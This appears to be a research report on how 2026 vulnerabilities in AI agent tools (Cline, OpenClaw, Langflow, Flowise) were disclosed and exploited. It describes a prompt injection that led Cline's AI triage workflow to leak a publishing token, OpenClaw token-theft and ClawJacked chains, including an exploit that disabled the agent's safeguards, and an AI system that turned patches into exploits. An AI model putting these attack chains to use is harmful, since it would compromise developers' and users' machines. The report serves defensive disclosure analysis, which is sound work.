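On 9 February Cline replaced its credentials for the two extension stores, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Its staff then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not display the exposed one.

The next day an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold valid credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan forwarded this to Cline, which answered on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens and that users did not need to do anything. Cline had also audited every release since 21 December and found none that it had not authorised. The audit could not show whether somebody still held a working token; for that, Cline would have had to test the old token. The anonymous person's claim about OpenVSX conflicts with Cline's account of a successful replacement there,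 but the claim about npm was consistent with what happened a week later. Snyk's timeline lists a second replacement of credentials on 11 February. In its letter to Khan of 17 February, Cline told him "You were right" and said that the exposed token had survived the replacement on 9 February, the only one it mentioned.

Cline could also have made the token useless by restricting token-based publishing. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the earlier releases of the command-line tool had all used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from a verified build job and needs no stored token. Npm advises maintainers who adopt this method to restrict publishing with tokens, but Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers from the package's metadata that Cline had not done so. Cline had told Khan on 10 February that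 its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but the person with the token bypassed that process by publishing directly to npm.

### What the tampered release did

The tampered version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own machine. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, sells monitoring for software packages, and its system flagged the release after 14 minutes because a user account had published it instead of the usual build job. But the release remained the current version for almost eight hours, and StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads. Automated build systems also download packages, so this is not a count of people. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) dates the entry in GitHub's advisory database to 19 February, so scanning tools that rely on the database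 could not have warned anyone during those eight hours.

Cline's advisory rated the severity as low. Plate agreed, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the release did not start OpenClaw's background service. He thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Likhith was more alarmed and described OpenClaw as giving an attacker a lasting foothold, but that danger depends largely on the background service that Plate says never started. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cline says nobody obtained user data.

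Bargury objected to the low rating, and he has a point if severity is meant to measure what an attacker could have done. Whoever held the token could have published almost anything under Cline's name. The damage stayed small because this person chose a harmless package, and none of Cline's safeguards limited that choice.

### What each failure contributed

Cline's failure to answer Khan's report did the most damage. The report had been in GitHub's private channel for 27 days when the attacker opened the first issue. If anyone at Cline had read it in that time and switched off the triage workflow, the copied exploit would have failed. Cline could not blame an unfamiliar problem, as Microsoft could with EchoLeak. It acted within half an hour once it paid attention, so the delay seems to have come entirely from how it handled reports. Cline had also received outside reports before. Mindgard's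 *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Code Execution via Prompt Injection* (2025) dates one to August 2025.

The theft probably would not have happened if the test had not been publicly visible. Someone might still have found the flaw, since the workflow's settings were public, the security company Aikido had already described the same kind of mistake, and the attacker was already looking for weaknesses in other projects' automation. But they would have had to find it before Cline fixed it on 9 February. Without Khan's text to copy, the attacker would have had twelve days left to notice the workflow, write an injection that Claude would follow, and work out the route through the cache.

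Khan was right to test on a copy, since a live test could have interfered with Cline's real releases. His mistake was to leave the copy public, when a private one would presumably have worked as well. As far as his account shows, he told only Cline the details, but from 2 January anyone who looked at his test repository could read the exploit text. Closing the repository later would not necessarily have removed the text from public view, because GH Archive keeps issues that their owners have deleted, as Bargury's search showed. From 28 January the attacker knew about the flaw, while the embargo still kept it from Cline's users.

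The publication on 9 February almost certainly reduced the harm. By then the attacker may well have held the credentials for all three distribution channels, including the extension, which had millions of installations. Cline replaced two of the three because of the post. If Khan had kept waiting, all three would have stayed valid and the vulnerability would have stayed open to others. The post may have affected the attacker's timing, since anyone reading it could expect Cline to change its credentials soon, but someone afraid of losing access would probably not have waited another eight days or written to Khan first.

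Deleting the correct token would have prevented the release of 17 February, but not the theft. This last error was not the main cause, and it mattered only because the attacker had waited. A more hostile person could have published a malicious extension in the days before 9 February, and replacing the credentials afterwards would not have helped people who had already installed it. In March, Willison (2026) blamed Cline's failure to handle the report promptly in *Clinejection*. That seems the right emphasis, though his short note leaves out how the attacker got the exploit.

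### Silence as a reason to publish

Khan waited 39 days before publishing. CERT/CC's usual 45 days would have ended on 15 February and Project Zero's 90 days on 1 April, so he was early by either standard. But if the vendor never answers, nobody is preparing a fix, and waiting protects users only as long as no attacker knows of the flaw.

Khan had grounds to doubt that. The techniques were already public, so he regularly checked Cline's build jobs for signs of an attack. He found the failures of early February, though his post does not say on what day. CERT/CC sometimes allows indefinite secrecy, but even that would end if there were signs of an attack. A finder who sees such signs and still can't reach the vendor has a strong case for warning users at once.

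Khan can be criticized for contacting only Cline. His timeline lists no message to CERT/CC, to GitHub or to Anthropic, whose software ran the triage job, and no message telling Cline when he would publish. A coordinator might have known whom to call. The rules announced in November 2026 include escalating to a coordinator after 15 days of silence, which in this case would have been on 16 January, twelve days before the attack. Publishing then would probably have prevented the theft too. With hindsight, Khan waited too long, although in mid-January he could not have known that anyone had seen his tests.

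A vendor's silence can justify publishing a warning without justifying the release of every detail. Khan's post explained the whole chain, gave an example of the injected text and named Cacheract as a ready-made tool for the middle part. Users could have followed his advice to turn off automatic updates and stay on a version known to be good without seeing the exploit, and Cline already had the technical details in his report. A short public notice that Cline was ignoring a serious report about its release process might have prompted the company to act just as quickly, although even a vague notice would have led capable attackers to examine the workflow.

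Publishing the details did little harm to Cline because the flaw was in its own build system. Cline could fix it for everyone, as the operator of a hosted platform can, and readers of the post had only about half an hour to exploit it. That fix did not protect other projects with similar triage jobs. Their maintainers could learn from the post what to change, but attackers could also learn how to target them.

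Khan's post got Cline to respond. "I guess full disclosure works?" he wrote afterwards, adding that it was a shame it had taken that. The link between disclosure and response is clearer here than with All-Hands AI's reply to Rehberger, because Cline fixed the problem within the hour and said outright that the post had prompted the fix. It told Khan that a report made on 1 January "should not have required public disclosure on February 9 to get addressed".

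### What Cline changed

Cline removed its AI triage workflows and says any replacement will have read access but won't be able to run commands. Release jobs no longer use the shared cache, and npm releases now go only through trusted publishing. When staff replace a credential, they must test that the old one no longer works instead of relying on a management page.

Cline was still changing how it handles reports when it wrote its post-mortem in February. It promised to create a formal disclosure process with set response times and to actively monitor the two channels Khan had used on 1 January. By June it had published a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that directs finders to a reporting programme.

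Cline received another serious report in spring 2026, under its new arrangements. *Cross the Cline* (Layani, 2026) describes a critical flaw in a server that Cline runs on developers' machines, which let websites they visited interfere with the agent. Layani's employer, Oasis Security, reported the flaw privately before publishing on 7 May. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents*, Layani says Cline's team "responded very quickly", and the article lists version 0.1.66 as the fixed version. This is only one case, but Cline's response was a marked improvement on its handling of the earlier report, which went unanswered for 39 days.

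OSV's record of that flaw, *CVE-2026-44211* (2026), published on 1 June and last modified in July, states that no patch was available at the time of publication. It also gives the affected versions as "2.13.0 and prior", which belongs to a different series of version numbers. A developer who relied on this entry instead of the press could have concluded that there was no fix to install.

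## OpenClaw, 2026: how much detail to publish once a patch exists

OpenClaw, the AI agent that the tampered Cline release installed, had many vulnerabilities in 2026. Its maintainers often fixed a flaw within about two days of learning of it, so finders rarely went without a reply, as Khan had at Cline. Finders had to decide how much detail to publish while many users were still running the old version.

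The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 at Anthropic's request, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, before it became OpenClaw. The agent is open source, and users install it themselves. They write to it through messaging apps, and it can read their messages, run commands on their machine and control other devices they have linked. A program called the gateway runs on the user's machine, checks who is connecting, stores the settings and relays commands, so whoever takes it over controls the agent. CyberInsider reported that the number of OpenClaw instances rose from 1,000 to more than 21,000 in the last week of January, the same week researchers reported the first of the flaws described below.

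### Nearly six advisories a day

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that surrounds the model in agents of this kind, retrieved 602 OpenClaw advisories from GitHub covering 31 January to 15 May, or nearly six a day. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 by mid-April, in three waves. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of that month, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first group, and 247 more came in March and early April.

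The advisory total partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. Socket, a security company, notes that reported flaws can increase quickly once researchers start to review a project systematically. GitHub advisories are also easy to publish. Getting a CVE requires applying to an authorised organisation and waiting, so many projects request one later or not at all. *OpenClaw is Cooked*, a highly critical blog post by flyingpenguin, reports that 413 published CVE records named OpenClaw as of 6 May. VulnCheck, a company authorised to assign CVEs, had issued 376 of them. The advisory and CVE counts are nine days apart, but the difference suggests that over a hundred advisories had no CVE.

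Few people running a personal assistant will read six security notices a day. Their sensible option is to install every new version without checking what it fixes, and those who do gain little from details about any one flaw. Details matter more to people who need persuading to update, or who can't update yet and want to know what to switch off.

### Four flaws and when their details appeared

OpenClaw numbers its versions by date, which helps establish when a fix came out. The table covers the flaws that the next three parts describe.

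| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Details published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the login token (CVE-2026-25253) | 26 January, by one of two finders | 28 January in the code; version 2026.1.29 | Exploit code in a post dated 29 January; another detailed account on 1 February |
| Reading of private files (CVE-2026-3689) | 20 February | Version 2026.2.21 | Full report on 21 February; brief advisory on 30 March |
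| Canvas access without a login | 20 February | Version 2026.2.19 | Full report by 4 March; brief advisory on 30 March |
| ClawJacked | Probably 24 or 25 February | Version 2026.2.25 | Explanation without code on 26 February |

### CVE-2026-25253: two finders and published exploit code

OpenClaw users can manage their agent from a control page in a browser. A malicious link could make that page connect to an attacker's server and hand over the user's login token. The gateway also failed to check which website a connection came from, so a malicious page in the victim's browser could reach an agent that wasn't exposed to the internet. Together, the two weaknesses let an attacker run code remotely after a single click by the victim.

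The security company Ethiack found the flaw with Hackian, its automated agent for testing software. Branquinho (2026) gives the timeline in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*. Ethiack started Hackian on a running copy of OpenClaw at 13:21 UTC on 26 January. Hackian had confirmed the flaw by 15:05, and Ethiack reported it at 18:02. The maintainers asked for a proposed fix, received one the next day, and fixed the flaw in the main code on the evening of 28 January. Branquinho writes that Hackian found the flaw fully autonomously. Extending the attack to agents on a user's own machine seems to have been joint work, since he credits some of those steps to Hackian and others to "we".

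A second company, depthfirst, had found the flaw with an automated system that reads source code. Its researcher Mav Levin combined that flaw with a weakness he had discovered himself, and the company published the result on 1 February as *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys* (2026).

The two reports concern the same flaw. Both describe the token theft and the missing check on connections, and NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, cites both. Levin also mentions that another person had reported the bug, without saying who. The exploits differ mainly in the last step, where Levin's turned off the agent's safeguards before running a command and Ethiack's asked the agent to run it. Both companies sell automated testing and want to show how fast it works. Still, two of their tools found the same flaw in a project about two months old,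 which is good evidence that an attacker's tool could have found it too. This point became important in the open-source debate of 2026.

Levin's post shows the faulty code, explains each stage of the attack and prints several of the messages it used. It appeared three days after 29 January, the date in the fixed version's number, which left users very little time to update. Ethiack seems to have given them even less. Its post is also dated 29 January and links to the complete exploit code, though Ethiack has since updated the post and may have added the link slightly later. If the link was there from the start, Ethiack released the full exploit on the day of the fix, and Levin's post added little for an attacker who had already read Ethiack's.

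Some defenders may have learned of the vulnerability days after others did. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* identifies a SecurityWeek article of 3 February as the first public disclosure, five days after the date on Ethiack's post.

### The Zero Day Initiative's brief advisories

The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, reports vulnerabilities to vendors and protects Trend Micro's customers against them before they become public. On 20 February it reported two flaws in OpenClaw's canvas, a panel in which the agent shows content to its user. One let anyone with the gateway's token read any file the gateway could open. The agent holds that token, so an attacker could also use prompt injection to make it fetch a file. The other let someone open the canvas without logging in if they shared a network address with a logged-in user, as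 people in the same office often do.

Zero Day Initiative's *OpenClaw Canvas Path Traversal Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 30 March, describes the file flaw in a few sentences. It names the component, explains that the software did not properly check a file path, and links to OpenClaw's advisory for the update. It contains no exploit code or steps for reproducing the attack. The notice on the other flaw, *OpenClaw Canvas Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), is equally short.

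By then, OpenClaw had published everything these notices left out. GitHub's page on the file flaw (2026) shows that Steinberger published the project's own advisory on 21 February, one day after the Zero Day Initiative's private report, and that the advisory reproduces the text of that report. It includes the faulty code, an example of the attack, instructions for reproducing it, and even the standard closing paragraphs, with their request that OpenClaw coordinate its release with the finder. The demonstration program was in a separate file, but few attackers would have needed it. The brief advisory came out 37 days later and linked to this text.

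OpenClaw also published the other report in full. OSV's *OpenClaw Canvas Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) shows that the text was in GitHub's public database by 4 March, 26 days before the Zero Day Initiative's notice. The fixed version, 2026.2.19, is dated one day before the finder reported the flaw, so the maintainers may have learned of it from someone else or found it themselves.

Neither side has explained why the private reports became public advisories. Workload is a plausible reason, because the maintainers were publishing more than twelve advisories a day in the second half of February. Attackers could therefore read the details that the finder had withheld. The Zero Day Initiative normally gives vendors 120 days to produce a fix and promises not to reveal explicit details before then. OpenClaw did not break that promise, since it had a fix, but it denied users the extra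 weeks that the brief advisories could have provided.

### ClawJacked: an explanation without code

Oasis Security, which later reported the flaw in Cline's local server, took a middle course. Its *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (26 February 2026) explains how any website could take over an OpenClaw agent on a visitor's machine. OpenClaw's gateway trusted connections from the same machine, including those made by a web page in the user's browser. It did not limit password guesses over these connections, and it approved new devices without asking the user. In Oasis's tests, a web page could try hundreds of passwords a second.

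The maintainers released a fix less than 24 hours after the report. Oasis doesn't say when it reported the flaw, but the fixed version's number, 2026.2.25, suggests 24 or 25 February. Oasis sent the maintainers working exploit code but left it out of its post. The post describes every weakness in order, so a competent programmer could probably have written the attack from it. Leaving out the code therefore mainly hindered people who could not write their own.

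Oasis's explanation, unlike the Zero Day Initiative's short notices, also gave users enough detail to work out a defense besides updating. OpenClaw accepts either a password or a long random token, so a reader who understood that the attack depended on guessing could have switched to a token until they could update. Oasis did not explicitly suggest this, and advised users to update at once and review what the agent could access.

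Close readers of the earlier posts would have recognised the first step, because Ethiack and depthfirst had both explained about four weeks before that a website could reach a gateway on the visitor's own machine. The fix Levin described made the control page ask for confirmation before connecting to a new address. This dealt with the stolen token but would not by itself have stopped a website from contacting the gateway directly. Detailed accounts can show other finders, and attackers, where a fix may be incomplete.

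### What is known about attacks

No public record reviewed here ties an attack to any of these four flaws. On 3 February CISA rated exploitation of the token flaw as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept was public but there were no known attacks (MITRE, *CVE-2026-25253*, 2026). The University of Toronto knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation. CISA gave the file flaw the same rating (GCVE, 2026), and OffSeq found no reports of attacks using it (*ZDI-26-227*). Oasis mentions no attacks in its account of ClawJacked.

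The evidence is limited, though, because these attacks would have been hard to notice. The gateway did not log failed password guesses from the user's own machine, so a ClawJacked victim might have found little trace of the attack. Cyera, a security company that later disclosed four more OpenClaw flaws, told The Next Web that each step of its attack looks like normal agent behaviour to ordinary security tools (*Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*).

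In February, the security company SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed OpenClaw instances with earlier breaches. SiliconANGLE (2026) took this to mean that some of those environments had already been compromised. This may be right, but a machine or network could have been breached long before anyone installed OpenClaw on it, so the figure is not evidence of attacks on OpenClaw.

### How many instances stayed vulnerable

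SecurityScorecard's scans are also the best evidence on the patch gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the company found 40,214 instances that anyone could reach over the internet. It classed 63% of observed deployments as vulnerable and 12,812 instances, almost a third of those exposed, as open to remote code execution, which would let attackers run commands on them. SiliconANGLE published these results on 9 February, eleven days after the date of the version that fixed the token flaw. Techzine reported that public exploit code already existed for three serious OpenClaw flaws.

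The company's own article from around the same time, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, puts the vulnerable share at only 35.4%. The share could have fallen this far without any existing user updating, because new users normally install the latest version. Of the 40,214 instances, 63% is about 25,300. If the total had grown to roughly 72,000 and every new instance ran a safe version, those 25,300 would make up about 35%. SecurityScorecard's Jeremy Turner said that exposure usually declines after a first scan, but that here it was growing. None of these scans followed the same machines over time, which would be necessary to measure how fast people updated.

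Many old installations seem to have stayed online. *ASTELD* (2026), an August paper that uses OpenClaw as a case study, cites reports of about 500,000 internet-facing instances, with more than 15,000 directly open to remote code execution through known flaws. The counting methods may differ from SecurityScorecard's, but a rough comparison suggests that the vulnerable share fell from almost a third to about 3%, while the number of machines an attacker could take over did not fall and may have risen.

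There is no reliable figure for how many instances ran without authentication. A claim that circulated online in spring 2026 put it at 63% of more than 135,000 exposed instances. SecurityScorecard's February figure for instances that were vulnerable for any reason was also 63%, so whoever made the claim may have confused the two.

Internet scans also miss most of the people at risk from the token flaw and ClawJacked. Levin notes that most users run OpenClaw only on their own machines, where scans cannot detect it, but both attacks could reach those users through their browsers. The patch gap for these two flaws was therefore larger than any scan could show, by an unknown amount.

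### CVE-2026-33579: a fix two days ahead of its CVE

Notices of OpenClaw's flaws reached different places on different days, so some users learned of them later than others. CVE-2026-33579 let someone permitted only to approve new devices approve one with full administrator rights. VulnCheck rated its severity at 9.4 out of 10. The fixed version is 2026.3.28, and GitHub's *GHSA-hc5h-pmr3-3497* (2026) shows that the project published its own advisory on 29 March. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) dates the CVE to 31 March, and the advisory entered GitHub's general database the same day.

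During those two days, the information was available to anyone who followed the project closely. Careful users could update before the flaw became widely known, but attackers could also read what was wrong and use the advisory to find the exact change in the code. Companies whose scanning tools rely on CVEs or on GitHub's database got no warning. A delay like this can help users if the early advisory is vague and the update installs automatically, because many would-be attackers also get their news from CVE listings. OpenClaw's advisory was specific, so the delay mostly favoured people who watched the repository, and attackers have more reason to do that than ordinary users do.

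The delay was much longer for the file flaw. Its full report entered GitHub's database nine days after OpenClaw published it, and OSV dates the CVE to 11 April, 49 days after publication. A company that relied on the CVE would have been unaware of the flaw for all that time, even though its exploitation was already documented in public.

An attacker might have found CVE-2026-33579 before any notice appeared, by studying the fix for an earlier flaw and looking for other places that lacked the same check. Averlon's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq* describes the earlier flaw, which gave the same excessive power through a different part of the gateway. OpenClaw had fixed it in version 2026.3.22. GitLab's *GHSA-hc5h-pmr3-3497* (2026) gives the title of the later advisory, which states that the approval command "reopened" the problem. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) records public exploit code on 6 April,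 six days after the CVE. Action1's *CVE-2026-33579*, an undated vendor page, lists no confirmed attacks.

### Whether the brief advisories bought users time

The Zero Day Initiative's short advisories almost certainly gave OpenClaw's users no extra time to patch, because the full reports were already public. It is unclear whether they would have helped if the maintainers had kept their own advisories short.

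Shorter advisories would probably have helped only a little, because attackers can study the fixes in an open-source project. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* used a public database to match 472 of the 602 advisories to the change that fixed the flaw, and recovered usable copies of the faulty code for 446 as test material. An attacker could build the same collection. A missing check on a file path would be easy to spot in it, and AI models can do much of the reading. In the 2026 Langflow case, attackers succeeded with only an advisory. Short advisories would still have slowed people who can run an exploit but cannot write one. They would be more useful for closed-source software that customers install themselves, because attackers have to work out the change from compiled programs.

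A brief notice can also fail to convey urgency, which matters on a platform with nearly six advisories a day. If it mentions only an unchecked file path, a busy administrator has little reason to treat it as urgent. The private report explained that a prompt injection could make the agent hand over passwords and keys, and knowing this is much more likely to make someone update. The Zero Day Initiative could have included that consequence without giving instructions for the attack.

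Of the three approaches, Oasis's seems the most sensible for an open-source agent. Explaining the cause of a vulnerability does limited extra harm once the fix is public, and it tells users who can't update what to change. Users didn't need Ethiack's complete exploit code to update or to understand why they should, but it gave unskilled attackers a ready-made tool just as thousands of people were installing the agent. Ethiack would have lost some publicity by waiting a few weeks to release the code, but there is no evidence in OpenClaw's record that users benefited from having it on the first day.

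Delaying the release of details also depends on the maintainers. A finder who wants details withheld should agree with them on the wording of their advisory, or send a short version for publication with the private report.

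## Langflow, 2026: attacks within 20 hours without published exploit code

No public record ties an attack to the four OpenClaw flaws, but attackers did exploit a flaw in Langflow, an open-source framework for building AI agents. The advisory for that flaw, CVE-2026-33017, entered GitHub's general database on the evening of 17 March 2026. According to *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a report by the security company Sysdig, which watched the attacks, the first attempt came 20 hours later. The report is wrong that no public exploit code existed by then, because the advisory itself contained a working proof of concept. The case shows how an advisory can help attackers more than the people it is meant to warn, but it can't show what withholding exploit code achieves, since nobody withheld it.

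### A flaw beside an earlier fix

Langflow users build chatbots and agents by arranging components on a screen. They can make a finished workflow public, so anyone with the link can use it without logging in. Most Langflow chatbots in production work this way. The server behind such a chatbot often holds keys for AI services and passwords for databases, which makes it worth attacking.

Security researcher Aviral Srivastava writes on HackerNoon that he found the flaw by reading an earlier patch. In 2025, attackers had exploited a part of Langflow that ran code from anyone who sent it, and the maintainers had fixed it by requiring a login. Srivastava starts an audit with what developers have already fixed, then looks for the same mistake in places they didn't check. He compared the part of Langflow that builds workflows for logged-in users with the part that builds public ones. Both accepted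 a workflow definition from the caller, which can include code for the server to run. A logged-in developer might need this to test an unsaved change, but the public part let anyone run code on the server without logging in.

Adding another login check would have broken every public chatbot, so the fix made the public side run only workflows already saved on the server.

### Three weeks from report to advisory

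Srivastava reported the flaw through GitHub's private channel on 25 February. The maintainers acknowledged it on 10 March, after he had sent a couple of reminders. They merged a fix into the public code the same day, then closed the advisory without publishing it. Srivastava objected that without a CVE, automatic alerts would not reach the projects that depend on Langflow. The maintainers agreed and published the advisory on 16 March. He writes that they were upfront about being new to the security process.

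He was right to oppose a silent fix, but he doesn't mention any discussion of how much the advisory should contain. On GitHub, a private report can serve as the draft of the public advisory, and this advisory still contained his test results. As with the Zero Day Initiative's reports to OpenClaw, text written to convince the maintainers became public.

| Date (2026, times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
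| 25 February | Srivastava reports the flaw privately |
| 10 March | The maintainers reply and merge a correction into the public code |
| 16 March | Langflow publishes the advisory on its own GitHub page |
| 17 March, 20:05 | The advisory enters GitHub's general database |
| 18 March, 16:04 | Sysdig records the first attempted attack |
| 18 March, 20:55 | An attacker begins copying stored credentials |
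| 25 March | CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| 26 March | JFrog reports that version 1.8.2, labelled as fixed, is still vulnerable |

### What the advisory contained

OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) preserves the advisory as it stood at 20:16 on 17 March, almost 20 hours before the first recorded attack. The advisory identifies the faulty part of the program, traces the attacker's code through it step by step, and lists the conditions for an attack. It also explains that a default setting removes the main obstacle of finding a public workflow to target. It then gives a complete demonstration, which Srivastava had run successfully six times out of six.

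In one place, Sysdig makes the narrower claim that no exploit "repository" existed on GitHub. That may be true, but an attacker who had the advisory didn't need one. The first requests Sysdig recorded also resembled the demonstration, down to the harmless command used to check that the attack had worked. Security testers often use that command, so the resemblance doesn't prove copying. Srivastava's longer article, *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), cannot have been the source if its Hashnode date of 19 March is right, because the attacks had already begun.

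Sysdig believes the description of the flaw would have been enough by itself. This is probably true for a skilled attacker, since the attack took a single request and no password, and the advisory explained where to send the request and why it would work. But the 20 hours don't show how fast attackers can work from a description alone, because these attackers had more than the description.

The advisory was much less useful to people who ran Langflow. It recommended a change to the source code but did not suggest taking the server off the public internet or putting it behind a login, either of which an administrator could have done that evening.

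### The first 30 hours

Sysdig set up vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys within hours of the advisory, using several cloud providers and regions. The first scans came from nuclei, a popular tool that tests servers for known flaws using small files called templates. The tool's official collection had no template for this flaw, so somebody had probably written one privately. Four internet addresses sent the same test, and Sysdig thinks one operator used all four.

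Attackers with their own scripts followed from about the 21st hour. An attacker at one address listed files on the server and then tried to install more software from a machine prepared in advance. Between the 24th and 30th hours, an attacker at another address collected the server's settings and searched for files containing passwords and keys. Both addresses sent data to the same server, which suggests a single operator or shared tools. Sysdig counted six addresses in 48 hours, but there may have been only two operators.

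The 20-hour count starts a day after Langflow published the advisory on its own page, so the interval was about two days for anyone watching the project. The corrected code had been public for eight days. Sysdig's decoys were not running for most of that time, so it could not have seen an earlier attack. Decoys also record only attempted attacks, and Sysdig gives no count of real victims.

On 25 March, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) reports that federal civilian agencies had until 8 April to apply the fixes. On the day CISA set that deadline, no official release contained a working fix.

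### Which version was fixed

Sources disagree about the fixed version because the fix was in Langflow's code well before it reached a release. GitHub's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) lists all versions up to 1.8.1 as affected and gives "None" under patched versions. Srivastava told readers to update immediately and pointed them to the code change, but no release included it yet. The only remaining option was a development build, and BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* recommended 1.9.0.dev8 or later. Companies are often reluctant to run unfinished software in production.

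The release notes for version 1.8.2 then mentioned a fix for the flaw, and both the National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's general database treated that version as safe. Langflow's own advisory, however, listed 1.9.0 as the fixed version, and 1.9.0 had not come out yet. In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) of the software company JFrog report that they looked through the changes in 1.8.2 and could not find the fix. They then ran a public proof of concept against the ordinary package and the container image of 1.8.2, and it worked on both. It failed against a development build, 1.9.0.dev18.

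The maintainers confirmed the mistake and quickly corrected the list of affected versions. By then at least some users had been trying to move to 1.8.2 for safety. One had asked for a 1.8.2 container image the day before JFrog's post, and the project had supplied it. OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), last modified on 10 April, lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version but still links to the 1.8.2 release as a fix.

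No official release contained a complete fix when the advisory appeared, or on 26 March, eight days after the attacks began. This seems a more serious failure than including exploit code. If the maintainers had released a corrected version first, careful users could have been safe on the day of the advisory. Instead, even the most careful users could only restrict access, try a development build or stop using Langflow.

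JFrog's test is also the best argument in this case for making exploit code available to people other than the maintainers. Without the test, users might have trusted version 1.8.2 for longer. But JFrog did not need a public copy, since it could have written its own exploit or asked Srivastava for one. The maintainers also had a working demonstration and could have run it before they announced a fix.

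### Flowise: 196 days to the first recorded attack

Flowise is a similar open-source tool for building visual AI workflows. Its flaw CVE-2025-59528 received the maximum severity score of 10. Flowise ran code that a user put in the settings for connecting to an MCP server, which again led to remote code execution. OSV's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) dates the CVE to 22 September 2025 and names 3.0.6 as the fixed version. SecurityWeek reports that Flowise released that version that month.

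VulnCheck, which runs a network of decoys, first detected an attack on 6 April 2026, 196 days after the CVE was published, according to an article on longform.social. In Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*, VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon says all the activity so far came from one address on the Starlink satellite network. VulnCheck found between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise instances on the internet but did not say how many ran a vulnerable version.

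Vulners' *Flowise JS Injection RCE* (2025) dates a ready-made exploit in Metasploit, a free toolkit that both professional testers and criminals use, to 22 November 2025. The exploit had been public for four and a half months when VulnCheck saw the first attack, so attackers had not been waiting for exploit code.

| | Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed release at publication | None | 3.0.6 |
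| Access an attacker needed | None, with default settings | A login or token, from version 3.0.1 |
| Public exploit code | In the advisory | In Metasploit by 22 November 2025 |
| First recorded attack | 20 hours after the advisory reached GitHub's database | 196 days after the CVE |

The need for a login probably explains much of the difference. An attacker could send the same request to every Langflow server on the internet and expect it to work on many of them. With most recent versions of Flowise, the attacker first needed a token or an account on each server. Flowise's advisory warned that "only an API token is required", which is a fair warning to a company whose tokens might leak, but the requirement still makes indiscriminate scanning much less rewarding.

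Some of the gap may also come from how closely people were looking. Sysdig deployed its Langflow decoys on the first day. VulnCheck's announcement records the first attack it detected, and a few targeted attacks using stolen tokens could easily have missed its decoys. The true interval for Flowise can't be longer than 196 days and might be much shorter.

The other explanations are weaker. Attackers knew Langflow from the 2025 flaw, but they also knew Flowise, because two of its flaws had been attacked before. Langflow offered more targets because its users couldn't install a fix, while Flowise users could. AI models also improved between September 2025 and March 2026, but that can hardly explain why attackers apparently left a finished exploit unused for months.

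A public scanner template may have mattered more than the exploit. xtr0nix (2026), in *Flowise*, published a template for detecting the flaw on 2 April, four days before VulnCheck saw the first attack. The first Langflow attackers had written their own template. Templates let attackers try thousands of servers with little effort, but they also let companies check their own servers. The timing of the April template and the first attack could easily be a coincidence.

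### Exploits that AI builds from patches

The Langflow attackers started with a working demonstration, but by November 2026 there was evidence that some attackers could do without one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on how attackers use AI, describes a system that its analysts found on an attacker's exposed server and named exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system combined several AI agents, some running on leading commercial models and others on models the attackers hosted themselves. It continuously compared widely used web software before and after each patch, worked out what flaw the patch had fixed, drafted an exploit and launched it.

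Google believes that this was the first attack in which no human took part at any stage of the intrusion, although people had built the system and supplied the keys for the AI models. Google attributes the operation to Russian speakers, partly because a configuration file contains a comment in Russian with instructions to enter those keys there and not in the chat. The server also held data taken from victims, mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education, so at least some of the attacks had succeeded. Otto gives no success rate or running cost for the system.

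Two months earlier, the same group at Google had written that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patched flaws than on unknown ones, because the model has a limited amount of material to examine.

Riley does not mention AI agent platforms among the targets. But self-installed platforms such as Langflow and OpenClaw are also programs with public code and a web interface, so there is no obvious reason the approach would not work on them. An open-source project can give attackers a head start by publishing the fix before the release, as Langflow did on 10 March. With cohttp, a software library, probing began before the fixed release.

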